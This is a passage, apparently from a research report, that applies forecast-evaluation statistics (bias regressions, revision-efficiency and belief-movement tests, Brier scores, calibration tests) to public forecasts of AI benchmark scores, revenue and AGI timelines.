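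Webb also showed that correcting for a real bias may not improve forecasts. The quarterly inflation forecasts of Wharton Econometrics, a forecasting firm, failed the joint test for 1970–84, with a slope of 0.60. Webb corrected 32 of them, each time using a line fitted only to earlier quarters. The corrected forecasts were slightly less accurate than the originals. Similarly, an official who adds a year to every date an AI lab forecasts could make the forecasts less accurate if the labs' bias changes over time.

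### The test applied to 421 forecasters

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked the public to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November and 20 January. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were independent forecasters rather than labs, but they expected faster progress than most people do.

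Four of the questions were about benchmarks scored from 0 to 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld of everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics problems. The group forecast is the median of the individual forecasters' medians, as Eli Lifland explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
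|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35 | 62 | 82 | +20.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2 | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |
| Average | 29.1 | 62.5 | 69.05 | +6.55 |

The average error is +6.55 points, so the forecasts were too slow on average. To see whether chance could explain this, take each error's distance from the average: −13.65, 13.45, 6.05 and −5.85. The squares add up to 438.05. The standard deviation and the standard error are then

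*s* = √(438.05 / 3) = 12.08

standard error = 12.08 / √4 = 6.04

and the test statistic is

*t* = 6.55 / 6.04 = 1.08

With four observations, *t* would have to be above 3.18 or below −3.18 to reject zero bias at the 5% level. If there were no bias, chance would still produce an average error at least as large as the one observed about 36% of the time.

For the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, the forecasts differ from their average by 25.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −22.5, and the outcomes differ from theirs by 11.85, 12.95, 3.55 and −28.35. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 924.7, and the squared differences of the forecasts add up to 1,163. So

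*b* = 924.7 / 1,163 = 0.80

*a* = 69.05 − 0.795 × 62.5 = 19.4

The squared distances of the outcomes from the fitted line add up to 389.2. With two degrees of freedom left, the standard error of the slope is

√(389.2 / 2) / √1,163 = 0.41

The slope is half a standard error below 1. For the joint test, compare the fitted line with the line of perfect forecasts, from which the squared distances add up to 609.7:

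*F* = [(609.7 − 389.2) / 2] / [389.2 / 2] = 0.57

The test would reject the joint hypothesis at the 5% level only if *F* exceeded 19. About 28% of the squared error comes from the average error, 8% from the slope and 64% from scatter that no straight-line correction would remove.

Neither test rejects the hypothesis of no bias, but with only four observations they were very unlikely to. The 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from about −13 to +26 points, so the forecasters could typically have expected far too much progress or far too little. The sign test is even weaker here, since all four errors would fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

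Few predictors are available for the efficiency regression. This was the survey's first year, so there is no previous error, and FrontierMath was too new to have much of a trend. Regressing the errors on the starting scores gives a slope of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.38. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the reported scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Using those as the starting scores gives a slope of −0.33 with a standard error of 0.30. Neither slope is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them shows why a dataset has to record what forecasters could have known and when.

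Some of the errors also have explanations that the regression cannot reveal. On Cybench, the survey listed the best score so far as 35% because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the forecasters had predicted the same 27-point gain from the correct figure, their error would have been 10 points rather than 20. On FrontierMath, the near-perfect median combines two groups with opposite errors. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among those made before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those made afterwards.

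Choosing different forecasters could also have reversed the sign of the average error. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked Metaculus users the same questions, and 8 to 15 people answered each one. In early 2025 their forecasts were 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench, 70.8% for OSWorld and 65.7% for FrontierMath. Measured against the same outcomes, their average error is −5.0 points (*t* = −0.6), which means the forecasts were too fast. Individual forecasters also differed. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, was too fast on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

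### Scores near 0 and 100%

These calculations unrealistically treat a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a model's capability. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, where nearly all the tasks are too hard or too easy. A large improvement in capability may therefore add only a point or two to a score near the top. Scores must also fall between 0% and 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be 88 points too high but at most 12 points too low. As a result, errors on high forecasts will tend to look different from errors on low ones even if the forecaster is equally good at both.

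A common remedy is to convert each score *s* into log-odds before calculating errors:

log-odds = ln(*s* / (100 − *s*))

The log-odds transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses this transformation to predict missing benchmark scores, after moving scores of exactly 0% or 100% slightly inward because their log-odds would be infinite. The transformation suits median forecasts because it keeps scores in the same order, so transforming the median score gives the median of the log-odds. Transforming the mean score does not give the mean of the log-odds.

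In log-odds, the four errors are −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld and +0.03 for FrontierMath. The 7-point miss on SWE-bench Verified now counts almost as much as the 13-point miss on OSWorld. The tests still do not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are unbiased. The average error is +0.27 (*t* = 0.8), and the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope falls to 0.65 (standard error 0.41).

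The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, but some benchmarks contain faulty questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores over time and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI thinks 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified questions are probably flawed. If that benchmark's true ceiling is 90%, its denominator becomes 90 − *s* and its error changes from −0.55 to −1.60. The average error over the four benchmarks then falls from +0.27 to +0.01, so changing the assumed ceiling of one benchmark removes the apparent tendency to be too slow.

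### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The survey also covered RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 represents a strong human solution and higher scores are possible. The median forecast was 1.1, very close to the outcome of 1.13. RE-Bench scores are not percentages, so they do not belong in the same regression.

The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The Metaculus forecast was $16.3 billion, so both groups were wrong in the same direction, unlike on the benchmarks.

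Part of the gap between forecast and actual revenue comes from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to Epoch AI's figure. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the gap, and faster growth than the forecasters expected accounts for the rest.

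They made the opposite error about public opinion, where the outcome was lower than they forecast. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This is the second-smallest error in percentage points among the questions scored in percent, but its log-odds value of −1.18 is larger in magnitude than the Cybench error because the forecast was more than three times the outcome.

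In four more questions, forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of a particular risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. According to the survey's final count, the first three ratings rose and OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. The weapons result is not clear-cut, because in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved after OpenAI changed its rating system.

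Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. These ranges contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The forecasters' revenue estimates were both too low and too confident. A test that used only the benchmarks would have missed this, and averaging the errors for revenue and public concern would have partly cancelled them, even though both were large.

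### Why one year of benchmarks is not enough

Mincer and Zarnowitz designed their test for a forecaster who repeatedly predicts the same quantity, always the same length of time ahead, so the error in one year is evidence about the error in the next. The four benchmarks provide one forecast each, all for the same year. A single advance, such as models trained to reason at length, could raise all the scores together. The errors are therefore probably correlated, and the four benchmarks provide less evidence than four independent outcomes would. Having 421 forecasters does not solve this problem, because they all predicted the same few outcomes.

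The slope also means something different when the regression compares benchmarks rather than years. SWE-bench Verified started at 55% and FrontierMath at 2%, so almost anyone would have predicted a higher final score for SWE-bench Verified. Much of the forecasters' apparent skill comes from knowing where each benchmark started. They were worse at predicting which benchmarks would improve most. They predicted the smallest gain for Cybench, 27 points, but it gained 47, almost as much as OSWorld.

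The regression needs many rounds of forecasts. Zarnowitz used 42 quarterly surveys of economists and included only people who answered at least 12. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, which will add a second year of data once the outcomes are known. At one survey a year, a forecaster who took part every year from the start would reach Zarnowitz's minimum with the forecasts for 2036. Quarterly forecasts of the same benchmarks would reach it in three years, unless scores hit the benchmarks' ceilings first.

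## What can be tested before the predicted event happens?

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression requires outcomes, which the most important AI predictions don't have yet. But when forecasters restate a prediction every few months, researchers can test the revisions before the event happens.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Let *F*ₜ be a forecast, made at time *t*, of a fixed event such as the inflation rate in December 2000. The revision is *r*ₜ = *F*ₜ − *F*ₜ₋₁. Nordhaus's condition for an efficient forecast is

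E(*r*ₜ | *r*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₂, …) = 0

In words, the expected next revision is zero whatever the earlier ones were. To check this, the researcher regresses each revision on the one before:

*r*ₜ = *a* + *b* *r*ₜ₋₁ + *e*

An efficient forecaster has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. If *b* is 0.5, a six-month revision tends to be followed by a three-month revision in the same direction, so the forecaster is responding to news too slowly. If *b* is negative, the forecaster overreacts and later reverses part of the change.

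Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, derive the condition from the ordinary definition of efficiency. Once the outcome is known, the forecast equals the outcome, so today's forecast error is the sum of all later revisions. With one period to go, the error is the last revision, so efficiency requires that revision to have an expected value of zero. With two periods to go, the error is the sum of the last two revisions. This sum must also have an expected value of zero, so the first of the two revisions must as well. The same argument applies to every earlier revision. An efficient forecast should therefore approach the outcome along a jagged path, because it changes only in response to news.

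Real forecasts are often smoother than that, as they were in 50 of Nordhaus's 51 tests. An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), examined about 1,200 forecast revisions from 1978–82, covering four major forecasters and their consensus. The forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern that suggested they disliked large, rapid changes. An AI company that has announced a date may move it in small steps for the same reason.

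### Pooling several events

A single event rarely provides enough revisions for a useful test. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed combining the revisions for several events in one regression. Bakhshi and colleagues did this at the Bank of England, using a Merrill Lynch survey of about 70 fund managers. The managers predicted British inflation for seven Decembers, from 1994 to 2000, with typically 23 monthly forecasts of each.

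The managers' average forecasts were too high for six of the seven years, and by 0.46 percentage points overall. But the managers showed no sign of responding slowly to news, as the coefficient on the previous month's revision was −0.06, with a standard error of 0.13. The bias appeared in the regression's constant, because they lowered their forecasts by about 0.04 points a month as each December approached.

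The standard error has to account for news that affects several revisions at once. If the pound falls, for example, fund managers raise their forecasts for this December and next December at the same time. When Bakhshi and colleagues treated such revisions as independent, they firmly rejected the hypothesis that the constant and the slopes were all zero. After they allowed for shared news, they could no longer reject it (p = 0.17). AI forecasts need the same correction, because one impressive model can shift many of them at once. Precision is also a problem, since even with well over 100 revisions, Bakhshi and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from about −0.3 to +0.2.

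Revisions can also be predictable because forecasters skew their forecasts on purpose. Clements considered how the test works when forecasters consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. Suppose a lab plans for an earlier date than it expects, to avoid running out of chips, and allows a bigger margin when it is less certain. As the release approaches, the lab becomes more certain and reduces the margin, so the planning date moves later in steps that an outsider could predict, even though the lab has misjudged nothing.

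### Why "always seven years away" can be rational

Nordhaus's condition applies to expected values, but AI timelines are usually medians. A median date can keep moving later for years even if the forecaster has made no mistake.

Suppose an event has a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, which means that its chance of happening in the next month never changes as long as it hasn't happened yet. The probability that it happens within *t* years is

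1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

and the median wait is ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 years. After five uneventful years the median wait is still 6.9 years, so the median date is five years later than it was at the start. A forecaster who says every January that the event is about seven years away is exactly right each time. But every revision is +1 year, and anyone could have predicted it.

The predicted date may even move back by more than a year for each year that passes. Suppose the forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.05 a year. The median wait is then about 6.4 years. Five years without the event make the lower hazard more likely, and the median wait from that point is 8.6 years. In those five years, the forecaster has moved the predicted date back by about seven years just by learning from the delay.

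The solution is to test the probability of a fixed statement, such as "this will happen within ten years of January 2026". With the constant hazard, that probability starts at 63%. If nothing happens, it should fall to 59% after one year, then to 55%, 50%, 45% and, after five years, 39%. A forecaster who still says 63% after five years is implying that the hazard has doubled, and can't consistently also say that the event is seven years away. Nordhaus's condition applies exactly to this probability, because it is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

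But even for a fixed statement, a run of revisions in the same direction is weak evidence of bias. In this example, there is a 61% chance that the first five years are uneventful and a perfectly efficient forecaster lowers the probability five times in a row. Each of those revisions is only four to six points, whereas the event's arrival in the first year would have raised the probability by 37 points or more. The frequent small falls and the rare large jump cancel out on average. A researcher who tests only predictions that are still open will miss the jumps, so the sample must also include events that have already happened.

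### How much a forecaster's mind should change

The size of revisions is informative as well as their direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster,

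expected movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

Once a statement resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the whole life of a forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast's starting value.

Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving this year and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of arriving next year. The probability that it arrives within two years starts at 75%, so the expected movement is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The probability can take three paths:

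| What happens | Chance | Path of the forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in the first year | 50% | 75% → 100% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Arrives in the second year | 25% | 75% → 50% → 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Does not arrive | 25% | 75% → 50% → 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |

The average, weighted by the chances, is 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.3125 = 0.1875, as expected.

The rule holds because, for a single step from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). A rational forecaster's expected change is zero, so this difference is also zero on average. If movement is consistently too large, the forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%, which is typical of people who overreact to news, whereas the forecasts of people who underreact typically show too little movement and tend to drift away from 50%. When a forecast is exactly 50%, the difference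 is zero whatever the forecaster does next, so the test cannot detect bias in that step.

A single forecast fails the test only if it swings wildly. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin estimated that a rational forecast starting at 50% has total movement above about 1.31 no more than 5% of the time. A swing of 20 points adds 0.04, so it would take 33 such swings to reach that figure. No single forecast can fail by being too steady. They give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, so if he wins, a rational forecast will have risen smoothly.

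With many forecasts, a researcher can compare average movement with the average fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 12 resolved statements if the forecasts start at 50%, or 34 if they start at 10%. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. They also tested prices for sports events on Betfair, a large betting market, which nearly passed after they removed very short-term fluctuations.

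An average like this can hide opposite mistakes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AI forecasters might therefore read too much into each new benchmark score but respond too slowly to important changes.

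The movement test doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any path of expected values, however erratic, could be likely under some process, because outcomes such as arrival dates have no natural limit. A large swing in probabilities is recognisable because they have a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

### Five years of revisions at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has published the history of two members' median dates for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows a selection of these dates. The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the project reported in April 2026.

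| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid 2029 | about mid 2033 |

Both forecasters made long runs of revisions in the same direction. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, then later twice. Kokotajlo moved his earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, then later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. In the full histories up to April 2026, excluding revisions that barely changed the date, Kokotajlo's next revision went the same way as the last one in six cases out of eight, and Lifland's in five out of seven. If a coin toss decided each direction, counts at least that high would occur 14% and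 23% of the time, respectively. Each record adds little to the evidence from the other, because the two men work together and respond to the same news.

Kokotajlo's median moved back by about three and a half years during 2025, which is more than the passage of time alone can explain. With a constant hazard, an uneventful year moves the median back by only one year. He attributed the first delay mainly to an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed about the gap between benchmarks and real work. The later delays could all have been reasonable if they reflected new evidence, but if they reflected the same argument, he was too slow to accept it.

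The forecasts in the series also don't all predict exactly the same event. Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", and his 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. By November 2026, the project's forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much. An assumption like that can make the predicted date earlier without any new evidence about the technology.

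In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold acceleration (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

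The team then shortened its forecasts sharply. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November all the team's forecasters thought the system would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

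This revision was large, but it doesn't violate the movement test. If Kokotajlo's probability for 2029 rose from 50% to 80%, the movement is 0.3², or 0.09, about a third of the total movement a rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect. Uncertainty also falls by 0.09, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are always equal for a step that starts at 50%.

The 4% figure is stronger evidence that something was wrong with the model, and the team is looking for the fault. But it is a single surprise, and forecasters who track many quantities will sometimes see an outcome to which their model gave a very low probability. The acceleration is also an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold.

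Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who shortened their timelines that month should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. On this view, their earlier forecasts were inefficient because they didn't fully use the available information. The AI Futures Project's record gives this some support. In April the team noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and said it put little weight on such claims. In November it moved toward their view.

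However, the same rule would have failed a year earlier. In early 2025, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all suggested that AGI or something like it was close, but independent forecasters spent the second half of the year moving their dates later (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). To establish inefficiency, a researcher would need to show that company insiders' views predicted outsiders' revisions over many periods, including 2025.

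### Metaculus: from dates to probabilities

Metaculus has a longer public record and far more forecasters. Its most quoted question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), has been answered by about 1,800 users. The median answer moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by late January 2026, according to Wiblin. He attributes the delay partly to the discovery that "reasoning" models, which had learned to work through mathematics and code, did not become equally good at messier tasks such as booking a flight. By mid-March 2026, the median was September 2032, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki.

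Applying the tests requires converting the dates into probabilities of a fixed statement. The last column below gives the probability of arrival by mid-July 2031, assuming a constant hazard at each reading.

| Reading | Median date | Implied probability by mid-July 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 50% |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | 39% |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | 40% |
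| End of January 2026 | November 2033 | 38% |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | 43% |

The constant hazard is an approximation, which we can check against one reading of a related Metaculus page (Anthony, 2020). At the end of October 2025, the middle half of that page's forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A constant hazard with the same median gives December 2028 to early 2041. The approximation is close for early dates, which matter here, but gives too little probability to late ones.

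The 28-month delay in the median lowers the probability by only 12 points. About half of that drop is due to the passage of time, since an uneventful 13 months would have reduced 50% to 44% with no other news. Total movement over the five readings is about 0.015, while uncertainty fell by only 0.004. This difference could suggest overreaction, but the movement is about 200 times too small for Augenblick and Rabin's test. Metaculus' forecasts for this one question cannot show whether its users update rationally. A useful test would combine this question with many others, most of them already resolved.

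### The same people, nine months apart

Changes in a platform's median can also come from changes in who is forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this by regularly surveying the same people. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists' answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 to a question about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists gave probabilities to levels of a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity.

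Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected rating rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07, to 7.25. Across the panel, 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

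This question is well suited to Nordhaus's test because the statement is fixed and the ratings are expected values. But each person has made only one revision, and the regression needs at least two. The average increase doesn't show that the first ratings were too low for the information available at the time, since everyone saw the same nine months of AI news. If the superforecasters' ratings rise by a similar amount in the next two or three rounds, that will be better evidence that they are updating too slowly.

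### No lab publishes a testable series

As of December 2026, no AI lab appears to regularly publish probabilities for a fixed set of dated statements. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI comes closest, but it includes neither probabilities nor the intermediate predictions that Greenblatt of Redwood Research had wished for. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 has not changed since October 2025, but the company's private estimate of its chances of meeting that target could change without the target changing.

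A lab could produce a usable record within three years. If it chose 12 statements it considered about 50% likely, all with deadlines in that period, and updated the probabilities every quarter, the total expected movement would reach Augenblick and Rabin's minimum of 3 by the time all the statements resolved. Twelve rounds of forecasts would also give up to 132 revisions for Nordhaus's regression, about as many as the Bank of England had, though revisions from the same quarter would largely reflect the same news.

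## How are stated probabilities and open deadlines scored?

If a lab did publish dated statements with probabilities, researchers would need a way to score them together and a rule for handling those still open.

### The Brier score and its parts

The most common score for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gap between each probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

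Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the event not happening, which is the same size, so his scores are twice as large. On the modern scale, the ten rain forecasts in his example scored 0.095. It rained three times, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

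Brier wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The second term depends only on the question. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that even perfect probabilities can score close to 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. A lab that predicts only near-certain product releases will score better than an independent forecaster who answers hard questions, so their scores are comparable only on the same questions.

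In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Murphy called this "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency.

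Take an invented lab that makes 20 claims. It gives ten of them 70%, and three come true. It gives the other ten 20%, and one comes true. The Brier score is 0.235. Since four of the 20 events happened, uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The other parts are

miscalibration = ½(0.7 − 0.3)² + ½(0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.085

discrimination = ½(0.3 − 0.2)² + ½(0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.010

and 0.085 − 0.010 + 0.16 = 0.235. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to read these numbers. If someone replaced the lab's 70% and 20% with the actual frequencies, 30% and 10%, the score would fall by 0.085, to 0.150. That is only 0.010 better than saying 20% every time. The lab knew a little about which events were more likely, but its exaggerated probabilities cost it far more than that knowledge gained.

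Murphy's method suits daily rain forecasts better than AI predictions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that it requires rounding forecasts into groups and gives biased estimates of the score's parts. It also assumes that "yes" means the same thing on every question. If one question asks whether a model will pass a test and another asks whether a model will fail one, the overall frequency of "yes" has no clear meaning, and rewording a question changes the parts. For a study of bias, a coder should word every statement so that "yes" means faster progress.

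### Testing calibration

The lab's ten claims at 70% should have produced about seven successes but produced three. If the claims are independent and each really had a 70% chance, the probability of three or fewer successes is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(10−*k*), for *k* = 0 to 3

which is 1.06%. This is an exact binomial test. It is one-sided, because it asks only whether the lab was too fast. A researcher who would have been equally interested in too many successes should double the figure to about 2%.

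When the probabilities differ from claim to claim, many researchers use a test that the statistician David Spiegelhalter published in 1986. It compares the Brier score with the score that a calibrated forecaster would expect:

*z* = Σ(*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √[Σ(1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*)]

If the forecasts are calibrated, *z* approximately follows a standard normal distribution. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) notes that the test needs no grouping and gives the most weight to confident predictions. For the ten claims, *z* is 2.76, giving a one-sided probability of 0.3%. The exact probability is more than three times as large, so the normal approximation is poor for samples this small.

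Spiegelhalter's test can miss a lab that consistently expects progress too soon, because a positive *z* only means that the forecaster was too confident. Suppose a lab gives ten claims 70% and ten claims 30%, and three of the first group and none of the second come true. Its probabilities add up to ten expected events, and getting only three has a probability of about 0.05% if those probabilities were right. But *z* is only 0.49, because the 70% claims make the lab look overconfident, the 30% claims make it look underconfident, and the two effects mostly cancel. Comparing the number of events with the sum of the probabilities is a better test for bias.

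Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found this pattern in real forecasts. The Brier score for yes-or-no questions was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 that calibrated forecasters would have expected, so *z* would be close to zero. But the median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. Dillon put the probability of 11 or fewer at 2.48%, using an extension of the binomial that allows each development to have a different probability. The true figure is higher, because the calculation treats the developments as independent.

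A regression can measure confidence separately from direction. Prieto used one to relate outcomes to the log-odds of the forecasts on 23 yes-or-no questions from an early Metaculus tournament. The inverse of the slope was 0.48, where 1 indicates calibrated forecasts and higher values indicate overconfidence. This suggests the forecasters were too cautious, but the 95% interval ran from 0.15 to just over 1.

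### Ranges and full distributions

Forecasters often give a range instead of a probability, such as the 80% ranges in the AI Digest survey. We can score these ranges by counting how often the outcome falls inside them. Dillon looked at 16 AI questions with numerical answers and found only two outcomes in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or fewer would land there about once in 480 times. Eight outcomes were on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side, so the forecasters were far too confident but did not consistently expect progress to be too fast or too slow.

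Forecasters' ranges can sometimes be shown to be too narrow before anyone knows the outcome. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Carlini (2025) reported in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that the ranges for a question about programming contests were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be. Respondents could have given a range of 0 to 100%, which was certain to contain it.

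If the forecaster gives a full distribution, the probability integral transform is a more informative check. It is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the outcome. If a lab gave a 20% chance to a score under 60 and the model scores exactly 60, the value is 0.2. A calibrated forecaster's values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe how to read a histogram of these values. Peaks at both ends mean that the distributions were too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they were too wide, and a lean to one side indicates bias. For test scores, values bunched near 1 mean that scores were higher than expected, so the forecasts were too slow. For dates, they mean that events came later than expected, so the forecasts were too fast.

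Prieto used this method and found no overall bias in the Metaculus AI tournament. He applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed spread of values and an even one. Forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress were often very wrong. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although for a calibrated forecaster they would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

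### Two ways to get the wrong answer from open deadlines

None of these checks says what to do with an event that hasn't happened yet. The obvious solution is to leave it out, but that makes forecasts look too slow. Imagine 100 forecasts of different events, each with a median of ten years and a constant chance of happening from year to year. If the forecasts are exactly right, about 29 events happen in the first five years:

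1 − 2^(−5/10) = 0.29

All 29 come before their median dates, by about 7.6 years on average. A researcher who scores only events that have happened will conclude that these perfect forecasters badly underestimated the speed of progress. When Dillon examined Metaculus's 41 questions about when something would happen in AI, seven had resolved. Six of the seven events had come early, five of them before the 25th percentile of the forecast.

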